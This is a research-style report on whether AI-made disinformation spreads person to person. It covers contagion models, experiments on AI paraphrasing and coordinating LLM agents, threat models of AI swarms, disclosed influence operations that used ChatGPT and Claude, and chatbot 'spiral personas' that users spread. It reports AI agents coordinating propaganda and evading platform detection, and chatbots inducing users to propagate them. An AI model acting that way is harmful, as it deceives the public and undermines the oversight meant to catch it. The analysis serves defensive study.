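Suppose an AI system holds 100,000 conversations about a false claim. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to people, depending on the group of persuaders. The example uses these figures and makes the following assumptions:

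- The false claim convinces people as often as AI's policy arguments won over opponents, so b is 48% for the AI system. Some of those opponents might have changed their minds anyway.
- One believer in five passes the claim on, whether they heard it from AI or from a friend. This value of s is invented, since nobody has measured it.
- Each spreader tells five people, none of whom has heard the claim before.
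- Every retelling is as convincing as the first.

The AI system then creates 100,000 × 0.48 × 0.2 = 9,600 seeds. The table shows what happens next, depending on how often a friend's retelling convinces the listener.

| Retelling convinces | Reason for this figure | λ | R | Total spreaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | A friend does no better than the least successful human group | 4.8% | 0.24 | about 12,600 |
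| 29% | A friend has 60% of AI's effect, as in Nickerson's households | 5.8% | 0.29 | about 13,500 |
| 48% | Trust exactly makes up for what the retelling loses | 9.6% | 0.48 | about 18,500 |
| 72% | Trust more than makes up for it (invented) | 14.4% | 0.72 | about 34,300 |

The effect on each listener shrinks at the second step in the first two rows and grows in the last. R stays below 1 in all four rows. Four believers in five tell nobody, so even if every listener believed every retelling, λ would be only 20% and R would just reach 1. Persuasion can't raise λ above s, so without a value for s, even very good evidence on belief can't show whether a campaign would spread by itself.

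The last assumption is the most doubtful, since a message may become less convincing with each retelling. If the success rate halves at every step, the total in the first row falls only from about 12,600 to 12,200, because few people hear the message third-hand. In the last row, it falls from about 34,300 to 19,500. Strong claims about long chains therefore need evidence that the message still convinces people after several retellings.

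If AI models refused to argue for the false claim in half of the conversations, there would be half as many seeds, and the total in the third row would halve. If instead half as many believers passed the claim on, the total would fall by about two-thirds, because each new believer would also be less likely to share it.

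## Can automated accounts create enough apparent support for people to join in?

In the calculations so far, one convincing message from one person could be enough to make somebody believe a claim and pass it on, but people often need to see support from several others first. Tom might ignore a call to stop paying his water bill if it comes only from Maria, but join in once several neighbours have. Spread that depends on this kind of repeated support is called *complex contagion*, and the formulas in the first section leave it out. An operator with many automated accounts could exploit it by posing as some of Tom's neighbours.

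### How one extra participant can tip a group

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of other people who must act before that person does. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 acts first, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and the process continues until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person, even though the group's average threshold would be almost the same.

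A single fake participant would remove the difference between the two groups. The two people with a threshold of 2 would see one real supporter and one fake one and join, and everyone else would follow. The same fake participant would have no effect in the original group, where everyone joins anyway. The effect of fake support therefore depends on thresholds that neither an operator nor a risk assessor can observe.

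Real groups are probably less finely balanced than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. If people sometimes act on impulse, someone might have started the second group off without a fake account.

### A network of ten people

Granovetter's 100 people can all see each other, but most people see only what their own contacts do. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) studies how thresholds work in networks like this. In its model, hearing something from another person counts towards a threshold, but hearing it again from the same person does not. One reason is that a strange story seems more credible when different people tell it. Joining in can also become more worthwhile or more respectable as others do it, and excitement can build in a crowd.

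People pass on some rumours after hearing them once. A private warning about tap water may well be one of these, but a boycott or a bizarre conspiracy theory is more likely to need several sources.

Suppose ten people, numbered 1 to 10, sit in a circle. Each is friends with the two nearest people on each side and joins in once two friends have.

- **Only person 1 has joined.** Persons 2, 3, 9 and 10 each have one friend who has joined, so nobody moves.
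- **Persons 1 and 2 have joined.** Persons 3 and 10 are friends with both, so they join. Persons 4 and 9 follow, then 5 and 8, then 6 and 7. The whole circle has joined after four rounds.
- **Persons 1 and 6 have joined.** They sit on opposite sides and have no friends in common, so again nobody moves.

If we add to the first case an automated account that only person 2 sees and mistakes for a friend, person 2 counts two supporters and joins. The other eight then follow as before, so the one account has led nine people to join.

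In this example, deleting the account prevents the spread only if the platform does it before person 2 acts. After that, the other eight still join, because all the support they see comes from real people.

In a ring like this one, a single friendship across the circle could carry an ordinary rumour to the other side, but Centola and Macy show that a message that needs two sources can cross only if three friendships link the same two neighbourhoods. Such messages therefore tend to stay inside close-knit groups, unless an operator already has accounts in the next group.

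### Does a second source matter in practice?

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested the theory on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each person had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". When a buddy registered for a new health forum, the participant got an email inviting them to register as well. In half of the networks, a person's buddies were often each other's buddies too. In the other half, Centola rewired the connections at random, so this was rare.

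After three weeks, an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registration had spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after two invitations than after one, and slightly more likely still after three. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one invitation came back to the forum, compared with more than 30% of those who registered after two.

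The participants were strangers who could not talk to each other, so the result is more relevant to fake accounts than a study of friends would be. Some of the invitations may not have come from people. Each of the 12 networks had one starting position that sent the first invitations, and the researcher apparently filled these positions, since the networks had 1,540 places for 1,528 participants. But the forum was genuine and registering took almost no effort, so this is weak evidence about whether people would join a false campaign.

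The experiment also shows that real thresholds are not strict. A second source raised the odds that someone would register, but each network started from a single source, so the first person to register must have done so after one invitation.

If people sometimes join after a single exposure, the predictions about which networks spread behaviour best change. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, simulated people who have some chance of joining after one exposure and a higher chance after several. Clustered friendships supply more reinforcement, but random ones reach more new people. Under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks did better by at least 5% in only 22% of the cases they modelled. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) also concludes that long-distance connections help when behaviour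 is partly random. These results are compatible with the finding that a second source persuades people, but they mean we can't assume a message needing reinforcement will stay in one part of a network.

### What fake support could do to R

If a second source makes people more likely to pass a message on, fake accounts can raise transmissibility, λ, as well as the number of seeds. Suppose each spreader sends a message to five people, and recipients who have already seen convincing fake support for it are three times as likely to pass it on (an invented figure). The table shows how R would change with the share of recipients who have seen the fake support.

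| Recipients who have seen fake support | R if λ is otherwise 5% | R if λ is otherwise 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Fake support could push a fairly contagious message past the threshold, but only if it reached at least half of the message's recipients at every step. That is difficult when Maria messages Tom privately, but easier in a public group or feed, where everyone who arrives can see the same comments.

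### The same claim in different words

Campaigns have long tried to create a *false consensus*, the appearance of wide agreement that doesn't exist, by posting identical text from many accounts. Identical text is easy to spot, so *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could make the tactic work better by rewording each copy. The paper calls the identical posts CopyPasta and the reworded ones AIPasta.

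Researchers had GPT-3.5 paraphrase real posts from two campaigns. One claimed that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen, and the other that an elite had planned the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers then divided 1,200 Americans into three groups. The first saw sets of ten posts in which seven repeated a campaign message word for word, the second saw sets in which seven paraphrased it, and the third saw control posts.

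Seeing the paraphrases slightly raised people's estimates of how many others agreed with the campaign's broad claim. Their estimates were 1.7 points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). Identical posts raised estimates by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The half-point gap between the two could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether paraphrasing creates a false consensus more effectively than copying.

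Neither kind of repetition significantly changed belief across the whole sample. Belief was low to begin with, at about 2.5 on a six-point scale for the exact claims, and both stories were several years old. Paraphrases raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats, and they raised perceived consensus more among people who knew less about the topic. Dash and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the differences need testing in further research.

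The results for sharing are the most relevant to unwitting spreaders. People who had seen identical posts were less willing to share one than the control group was. People who had seen paraphrases were about as willing as the control group. So rewording may have avoided a penalty for obvious repetition, but the apparent support didn't make anyone keener to join in. (Here too, the direct difference between paraphrases and copies fell short of significance.)

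Dash and colleagues think their results are probably a lower bound, since participants saw the posts only once and real campaigns can last for months. That may be right for belief, which grows more when repetitions are spread over time. But seven out of ten posts came from the campaign, which is a very high share. Participants in both groups rated the posts above 5 out of 6 for trying to persuade them, so rewording hadn't disguised the purpose.

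Paraphrasing did make the AI-written posts hard for software to detect. Five tools for detecting AI-written text averaged between 51% and 64% accuracy at telling the paraphrases from the original posts, where guessing would score 50%.

### AI agents that campaign together

A campaign might go beyond paraphrasing by giving each account its own AI agent and letting the agents organise themselves. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this at the University of Southern California (USC) on a small imitation of X, in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. Ten agents campaigned for a political candidate and tried to spread a hashtag. Another 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users. Half of these were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed it.

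The researchers compared three levels of coordination. At the first, the campaigning agents knew only their goal. At the second, they also knew who their teammates were. At the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a shared plan.

| Average result | Goal only | Known teammates | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' re-shares that went to fellow campaigners' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
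| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Posts per cascade | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Steps from the original post to the furthest one | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Knowing who their teammates were made the agents coordinate almost as closely as a shared plan did. Orlando and colleagues describe this coordination as emerging without guidance. But they write in their appendix that the prompt for the second level added "explicit instructions for coordination", which makes the result less surprising.

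Coordination made the campaign's broadcasts somewhat bigger by bringing in more ordinary users at the first step, but it hardly increased spread from person to person. The average depth was 0.6 or less, so at least 40% of the campaign's posts must have had no response, and there can't have been many long chains. The mix of ordinary users who responded also stayed about the same.

The campaign's presence was also unrealistically large, since its agents made up a fifth of the population and each user could see up to 100 recommended posts per round. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that the team later got consistent results in a simulation with 500 agents. This makes it less likely that the coordination was a quirk of a tiny network, but it doesn't show how real people would respond.

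### Why simulated users may follow too easily

The ordinary users in the USC simulation were also language models. More than 80% of the sympathetic ones adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts, but there are good reasons to doubt that people would adopt it as readily.

*The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Hitz, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared models directly with people. In earlier experiments, just under 600 Americans had chosen between imaginary climate policies or messaging apps after learning, among other things, what percentage of their friends supported or used each one. The researchers gave the same choices to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash and told the models to answer as particular participants with a given age, income and so on.

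The models tended to have lower thresholds than the people they were imitating. In the policy experiment, friends' support accounted for 13% of the weight in people's choices, 32% in Gemini's and 51% in GPT-3.5's. Hitz and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from research on social influence that people follow their friends. Models may also give too little weight to things that make people hesitate, such as cost, embarrassment or having to persuade their family to switch messaging apps too, because models don't face these problems themselves.

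Hitz and colleagues then simulated spread through 18 real social networks. When GPT-3.5 agents replaced a fifth of the people, support for a policy spread 1.14 times as far on average and a new app spread 2.22 times as far. So AI agents that run many of a platform's accounts could amplify a campaign by joining it. But the researchers also warn that forecasts based on language models may systematically overestimate how far something will spread among people.

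Both models are old, and newer ones may imitate people better. The USC team used a different model, Llama 3.3, so we can't scale down the team's results by the same factor. A random draw also helped decide when the simulated agents acted, which makes the adoption rates an even poorer guide to human behaviour. The simulation is better evidence of how AI campaigners would behave, because real ones would also be language models.

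### The case for worrying about swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument that such campaigns are dangerous. The paper defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, pursue shared goals in varied wording and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. It argues that people often update their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to think than in response to evidence. A swarm could plant the same idea in many separate communities, so that the idea appears to have broad support. People who mistook this for independent agreement might then share the idea themselves.

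Agreement among several people is stronger evidence when each of them reached the conclusion independently. If ten neighbours each notice a strange taste in the water, that is good evidence that something is wrong. Ten accounts run by one operator provide no more evidence than one account, but a reader who can't tell the difference will treat them as ten independent sources. A one-to-one conversation with an AI system, however persuasive, can't create this appearance of independent agreement.

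Automated accounts may have less influence because people discount strangers. Centola and Macy expect people to need more confirmation when a story comes from a distant contact, and in the Facebook voting experiment described earlier, nearly all the influence passed between close friends. Centola's health forum shows that strangers can still influence people when joining takes little effort. A swarm's accounts might also stop seeming like strangers if they keep the same identities for months, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

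Platforms also remove coordinated accounts. Rewording posts hides the link between them, but it doesn't hide how the accounts behave as a group. In the USC simulation, pairs of campaigning agents had about three times as much overlap in what they re-shared as pairs of ordinary users. According to Ballon, the researchers think platforms could detect such patterns even when every post looks natural. Agents could avoid detection by supporting each other less, but they would lose some of the benefit of coordinating. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to learn to imitate real grassroots movements, which also coordinate, so stricter detection would catch more innocent people. Platforms may also hesitate to remove fake accounts for commercial reasons, since these accounts inflate their user numbers.

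Fake accounts may also mostly reach each other, or people who already agree. At least 82% of the campaigning agents' re-shares went to their own side. Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human operators, which AI could change. But if the cheaper posts still reach only the same 1%, most people who receive a friend's message will never have seen the fake support, and R will stay near the top row of the table.

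Field evidence can't yet settle the dispute. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply local knowledge and credibility while AI provides volume and translation. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a successful swarm would look like ordinary public opinion.

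Their paper, which concentrates on Mali and Ethiopia, also describes a way for false consensus to spread without convincing many people online. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but they include many of the journalists, teachers and religious leaders whom others rely on for news. A radio presenter who mistakes a swarm's posts for public opinion could repeat its claims to listeners who have never seen the accounts. Those listeners would probably miss a correction or warning label that appeared only online.

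## Have real people spread AI-made campaigns?

People, not autonomous swarms, ran most of the operations described below, and they used AI to write or translate some of the material. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. These cases are the nearest thing to field evidence on whether real people pass on what such campaigns produce, but they seldom include data on who shared what with whom. Investigators therefore grade a campaign by where its content turned up.

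### Six levels of breakout

The usual yardstick comes from Ben Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). It has six categories, illustrated here with the false water warning.

| Category | Where the message goes | The water warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | It stays in the town's online group |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | It crosses into other groups on the same app |
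| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Different groups share it on different apps |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | A newspaper repeats it |
| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for mayor repeats it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The town shuts off the supply |

Outsiders can apply the scale as soon as they find a campaign. Brookings, the think tank that published it, explains that they don't have to measure whether anyone's behaviour changed. But a campaign's category is a poor guide to its R. A warning that friends forward through half the private chats in a town could stay in Category 2, while an article that one editor accepts and nobody reads goes into Category 4. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits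 operations that seek virality but is more limited for others.

The table gives OpenAI's ratings for the main operations discussed below. (Nimmo now works there and is one of the investigators who write its reports.)

| Operation | Disclosed | Apparent origin | Main use of AI | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News | 2024 and 2025 | Russia | Articles, images, video scripts | 2 (originally 3) |
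| Nine—emdash Line | October 2025 | China | Social media posts | 2 |
| Trolling Stone | February 2026 | Several countries | Comments, short articles | Low 4 |
| No Bell | February 2026 | Russia | Posts, long articles | Low 4 |
| Fish Food | February 2026 | Russia | Posts, comments | High 3 |
| Tech and Tariffs | June 2026 | China | Comments, cartoons | 1 |
| Burke Institute | August 2026 | Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Low 3 |
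| Bogus Bylines | October 2026 | Iran | Articles, emails to editors, comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Dark Clark | October 2026 | Russia | Internal reports | 5 |

### Fake accounts with few real listeners

OpenAI's first disclosure, in May 2024, covered five influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. They used AI mainly to write posts and comments, and none rated higher than Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Meta removed the Israeli operation's accounts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta wrote in its threat report for early 2024 that about 500 accounts had followed the operation's Facebook pages and that real users often replied to its comments by calling them propaganda.

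Later campaigns that relied on fake accounts did little better. Often, the only accounts that replied to or reposted Nine—emdash Line's posts belonged to the same network, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Trolling Stone defended a Russian "cult leader" under arrest in Argentina, partly by commenting on Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music, and one reply to these comments read "eh????".

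The operators of a Chinese campaign against American data centres had ChatGPT write messages from invented immigrants to a YouTuber, hoping to encourage videos critical of the United States. A YouTuber who believed the messages and made such videos would have spread the campaign unknowingly, but OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no evidence that the campaign spread beyond its own activity.

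OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a much larger Chinese effort. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. The videos OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular meme on the art-sharing site Pixiv had 108.

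The same user recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received more than 300 shares or comments. That could be as many as one post in 333. Among the Twitter links from 2011 and 2012 described earlier, only one in 4,000 reached even 100 people. The unit's posts were probably not so much more likely to spread. The operation's thousands of accounts could have shared and commented on each other's posts, and the user may have exaggerated the results to please a superior.

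Campaigns that reached many people often did so without anyone passing the message on. Fish Food supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Once, the operator generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts posted one each. The most popular got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably determined the difference. Both tweets had fewer views than their accounts had followers, so all the views could have come from those followers.

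Recommendation systems can also supply an audience. Stop News apparently ran a TikTok channel on which an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia. The channel had about 1,900 followers, but its most popular video had 63,300 views. Unless somebody bought those views, TikTok presumably showed the video to many people who didn't follow the channel. A companion channel on YouTube had about 255,000 views in total. OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos.

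Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported a more automated operation in *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025). A commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, and to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of the content went viral, but the operator seemed to prefer slow, long-term engagement. An automated account can interact with real users without getting a reply, so tens of thousands is an upper limit on how many people responded, and the actual number was probably much lower.

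Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) mostly covers what operators asked its Gemini models to do, such as research, writing and translation. It has little evidence on whether anyone shared the resulting content.

### Editors who pass a campaign on

AI-assisted campaigns have spread further when they placed articles in news outlets. An editor who publishes such an article in good faith unknowingly spreads the campaign to a very large audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that a Chinese operator used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles attacking the United States, and that mainstream outlets in Latin America published them.

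No Bell also had more success with its articles than with its social media. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none. But African news sites published articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline and no credible evidence that Godsin existed.

The Bogus Bylines campaign offered articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. That is about one article every five days, which a small team could have managed without AI. ChatGPT probably helped mainly by improving the English.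 Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that AI helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

Publication doesn't always mean that the operators fooled an editor, though. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before they appear, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI couldn't establish how Trolling Stone got its articles into regional Argentinian outlets. Some outlets take money, and one user's draft list of services for Rybar included paid publications in French-language media. An outlet that knowingly sells space is promoting the material for pay rather than spreading it unwittingly.

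OpenAI first put Stop News in Category 3, largely because British websites appeared to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM (the French government's agency for detecting foreign disinformation) and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content to the sites without the sites' knowledge, so OpenAI lowered the campaign's rating to Category 2.

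It is also unclear how many readers shared the articles that editors accepted. One outlet that published Bogus Bylines had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that is only its potential audience. Still, Bot Mutiny reports that, across OpenAI's 30 cases, operations that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This fits the Twitter data, in which one well-placed source usually contributed more than a long chain of ordinary sharers.

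### Staff and activists who didn't know

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes the company's only Category 5 case, Dark Clark. Its operators appear to have controlled a "Social Research Center" in Latin America through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Local employees did research for the centre, apparently unaware that it was a Russian operation. Antoniuk reports that much of what the centre published seems to have been the employees' own work, done without AI.

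The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior. They also used it to create fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material circulated online, and at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to respond.

In one case, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima while posing as the regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles regard with hostility. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. It isn't clear how much of this the operators caused. OpenAI warns that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

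Recruiting local people under a false identity predates generative AI. Antoniuk notes evidence linking Dark Clark to an organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. Prigozhin also funded the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose staff posed as American activists before the 2016 US election.

Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, described in a 2019 report how the agency organized rallies. Its staff announced a rally from fake activist accounts, invited the accounts' followers, and then asked an American who seemed interested to coordinate the event in person. Some rallies drew few people or none, while others drew hundreds. The Trump campaign posted about one in Miami on the candidate's Facebook page. Facebook told the Senate that about 338,000 accounts had seen the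 agency's 129 events and that about 62,500 had said they would attend.

Most of these activists already held the views that the rallies promoted, and the deception was about who was asking them to take part. Similarly, in the petition experiments described earlier, AI conversations gained most of their extra signatures from people who already agreed. Fact-checking is less useful in such cases because there may be no false claim to correct. Some participants might have stayed away if they had learned before the rally that a Russian company was organising it.

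The people who attended weren't necessarily recruiting others, so the figures don't measure R. Still, they are evidence that a few dozen willing coordinators can do things that fake accounts can't, such as appear in public and talk to reporters. AI could make it cheaper to contact potential coordinators and help the invented activist write more fluently, but it is less clear that AI would make people more willing to organise a rally.

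### The highest level so far

Category 5 is the highest rating that OpenAI has given, but Dark Clark wasn't the first campaign with some AI content to reach prominent people. In 2023, DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, began using AI to rewrite other publications' articles. Later that year, the site helped spread a false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with aid money. American politicians repeated the story, which would meet the definition of Category 5. AI made the website look busier and more like a real newspaper, but it may not have been used to invent the story.

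A campaign can reach a high category with an R of practically zero, as one incident that fits the wording of Category 6 shows. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls contributed to a policy response within three weeks, when the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing restrictions on robocalls covered AI-generated voices. But the calls went directly from the operator to the voters, and no voter had to pass anything on.

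The Internet Research Agency's rallies arguably belong in Category 6 too, because they were a form of concrete action. If so, the highest-rated AI-assisted operation hasn't surpassed what a Russian company did in 2016 without generative AI. OpenAI says the two operations it exposed in October 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

### How much AI-made content circulates?

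In case reports, investigators start with an operation and look for its audience. Researchers can also start with what people are sharing and count how much of it AI produced. This can reveal AI content even if no company has identified its source.

For *How prevalent is AI misinformation?*, Garimella and Chauchard (2024) collected private WhatsApp messages from about 500 volunteers in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Of nearly 2,000 messages labelled "forwarded many times", about 1% contained AI-generated content. Messages with this label have already passed through several people, so the sample is close to the person-to-person spread that matters here.

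The result doesn't show whether AI content spreads more or less readily than other content, because that depends on AI's share of all the messages in these chats. If AI had made 0.1% of them, a 1% share of the viral ones would mean that AI messages were about ten times as likely as others to go viral. If AI had made 5%, they would be about a fifth as likely. AI-written text is also hard to recognise, so the true share of viral messages made by AI may have been higher than 1%. The messages predate the current image and video tools, so 1% is a poor estimate for late 2026.

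AI-generated falsehoods seem to spread unusually well on X. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) analysed 91,452 misleading posts that users had flagged through Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections. AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts than other misleading posts but were significantly more likely to go viral. They were also more entertaining, more positive in tone and slightly less believable.

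That combination suggests that many people shared them for fun. A funny fake video can have a high λ even if few recipients believe it, though someone further along may still take it seriously. The sample also includes only posts that somebody noticed and wrote a note about, so it would rarely include obvious fakes that few people saw or convincing fakes that nobody questioned. The study is therefore better evidence about conspicuous AI content than about covert campaigns.

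Livernoche and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* by running a detection tool on images from nearly 188,000 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They classified 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes, a much higher share than in the Indian study. However, most of these were harmless or unrelated to politics, and the harmful ones received only 0.12% of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were less common but drew more engagement. These figures cover only public posts and images, not what an AI system might have told voters in private conversations.

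The most widely shared AI image of 2024, "All Eyes on Rafah", spread without needing to deceive anyone. It showed an imaginary camp where rows of tents spelled out the slogan. Instagram users shared it more than 40 million times within days of an Israeli strike on displaced people in Rafah, in southern Gaza. Instagram's "Add Yours" feature let anyone who saw the image add it to their own story, visible to all their followers, with a couple of taps.

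Some people may have thought the picture was a photograph, but they could support its message without believing that. Celebrities and news coverage also brought it to huge audiences, so we can't estimate R directly from the total. 40 million would be far too high a forecast for a deceptive campaign, because the image expressed an opinion that many people already held about an event already in the news. The image is better evidence about the sharing step, since it shows that AI-made content can spread on an enormous scale when people care about a subject and sharing takes almost no effort. A covert operator could try to attach a false claim to a cause like this, but would still need to find one that people were so eager to share.

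### What the record could miss

No single company can observe a whole campaign. OpenAI sees what operators ask ChatGPT to write but has to search for the posts afterwards, while a social platform sees the posts and shares but usually not the prompts. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) describes disclosed cases as a lower bound on the use of AI in such operations, because providers miss some and nobody monitors models that operators run on their own computers. The Chinese unit that targeted Takaichi claimed to have experimented with locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

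A visible audience can also overstate how many people a campaign attracted, because operators may take over accounts that already have followers. A Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" in the No Bell network had previously been called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators had acquired it from somebody else. In another Category 2 operation, an X account called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers, but OpenAI suspected that somebody had hijacked an old account. Deletions can make an audience look smaller than it was. By the operator's own count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days, so OpenAI could examine only what was left.

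Another reason failed campaigns are probably over-represented is that investigators often find an operation through its mistakes, such as stock profile photos or a phrase that only a Russian speaker would use. A more careful operation might last longer and persuade more people. Some bias runs in the other direction, since a false claim that reaches millions attracts journalists and fact-checkers. But they can usually show that a claim is false more easily than they can find out who started it, so a successful AI campaign could be recorded as an ordinary rumour.

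Even if the 30 operations were a fair sample, they could miss rare successes. If one campaign in 20 spread by itself, the chance of seeing no successes among 30 would be 0.95 to the thirtieth power, or 21%. If one in ten did, the chance would be 4%. Frequent success is therefore unlikely for campaigns of the kind OpenAI detects, but an operator who can run many campaigns may be satisfied with one success in 20.

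Modest spread would be even harder to notice. At an R of 0.25, the level in the newsletter campaigns, every 10,000 seeds would recruit about 3,300 further spreaders. If those people forwarded the message in private chats, OpenAI and outside researchers probably wouldn't see it. Low public engagement is good evidence against an R above 1 on public platforms, where exponential growth would soon become obvious, but it does little to distinguish an R of 0.25 from zero.

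The Biggest difference between the disclosed operations and the experiments is the method of persuasion. Nearly all the operations used AI for posts, comments and articles, while the experiments with the largest effects used long one-on-one conversations. Some operators have begun to reply to real users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how promoters of the fake Burke Institute answered strangers' posts on Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute's channel. These short advertisements are very different from the ten minutes of argument that convinced people in the laboratory.

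The poor results of fake accounts therefore don't rule out that a campaign of private conversations would do better. Such a campaign might leave almost no public trace until the people it had convinced began to repeat its claims. Reports on covert operators would also leave out a persona that chatbot users chose to promote on their own, since there might be no operator to find.

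## Have chatbots persuaded their own users to spread them?

In spring 2025, some chatbot users began posting texts meant to make other people's chatbots take on the same persona as their own. These personas had developed over long conversations and claimed to be conscious. No operator seemed to have planned the texts. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) called the characters "spiral personas" because so many of them talked about spirals. If strangers try the texts and start posting too, the personas spread through the chatbots' own users.

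### From a conversation to a post

Most of the cases Lopez found began with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Typically, a user reported that the chatbot had "awakened", often after a few days of conversation. The user came to see it as a friend or partner and introduced it on Reddit, usually with a long statement by the chatbot about its own consciousness. The user then posted less about earlier interests, and the chatbot wrote more and more of the posts.

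Some users later published short prompts meant to produce a similar character elsewhere. Others saved a longer description of their own character so they could recreate it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. The cycle is complete when someone else pastes in one of these texts, grows attached to the resulting character and posts about it.

Lopez tried a few of the prompts on GPT-5 and got a similar character about half the time. So the prompts can bring out such a character in a model, but a reader who tries one out of curiosity may soon close the chat and never mention it to anyone.

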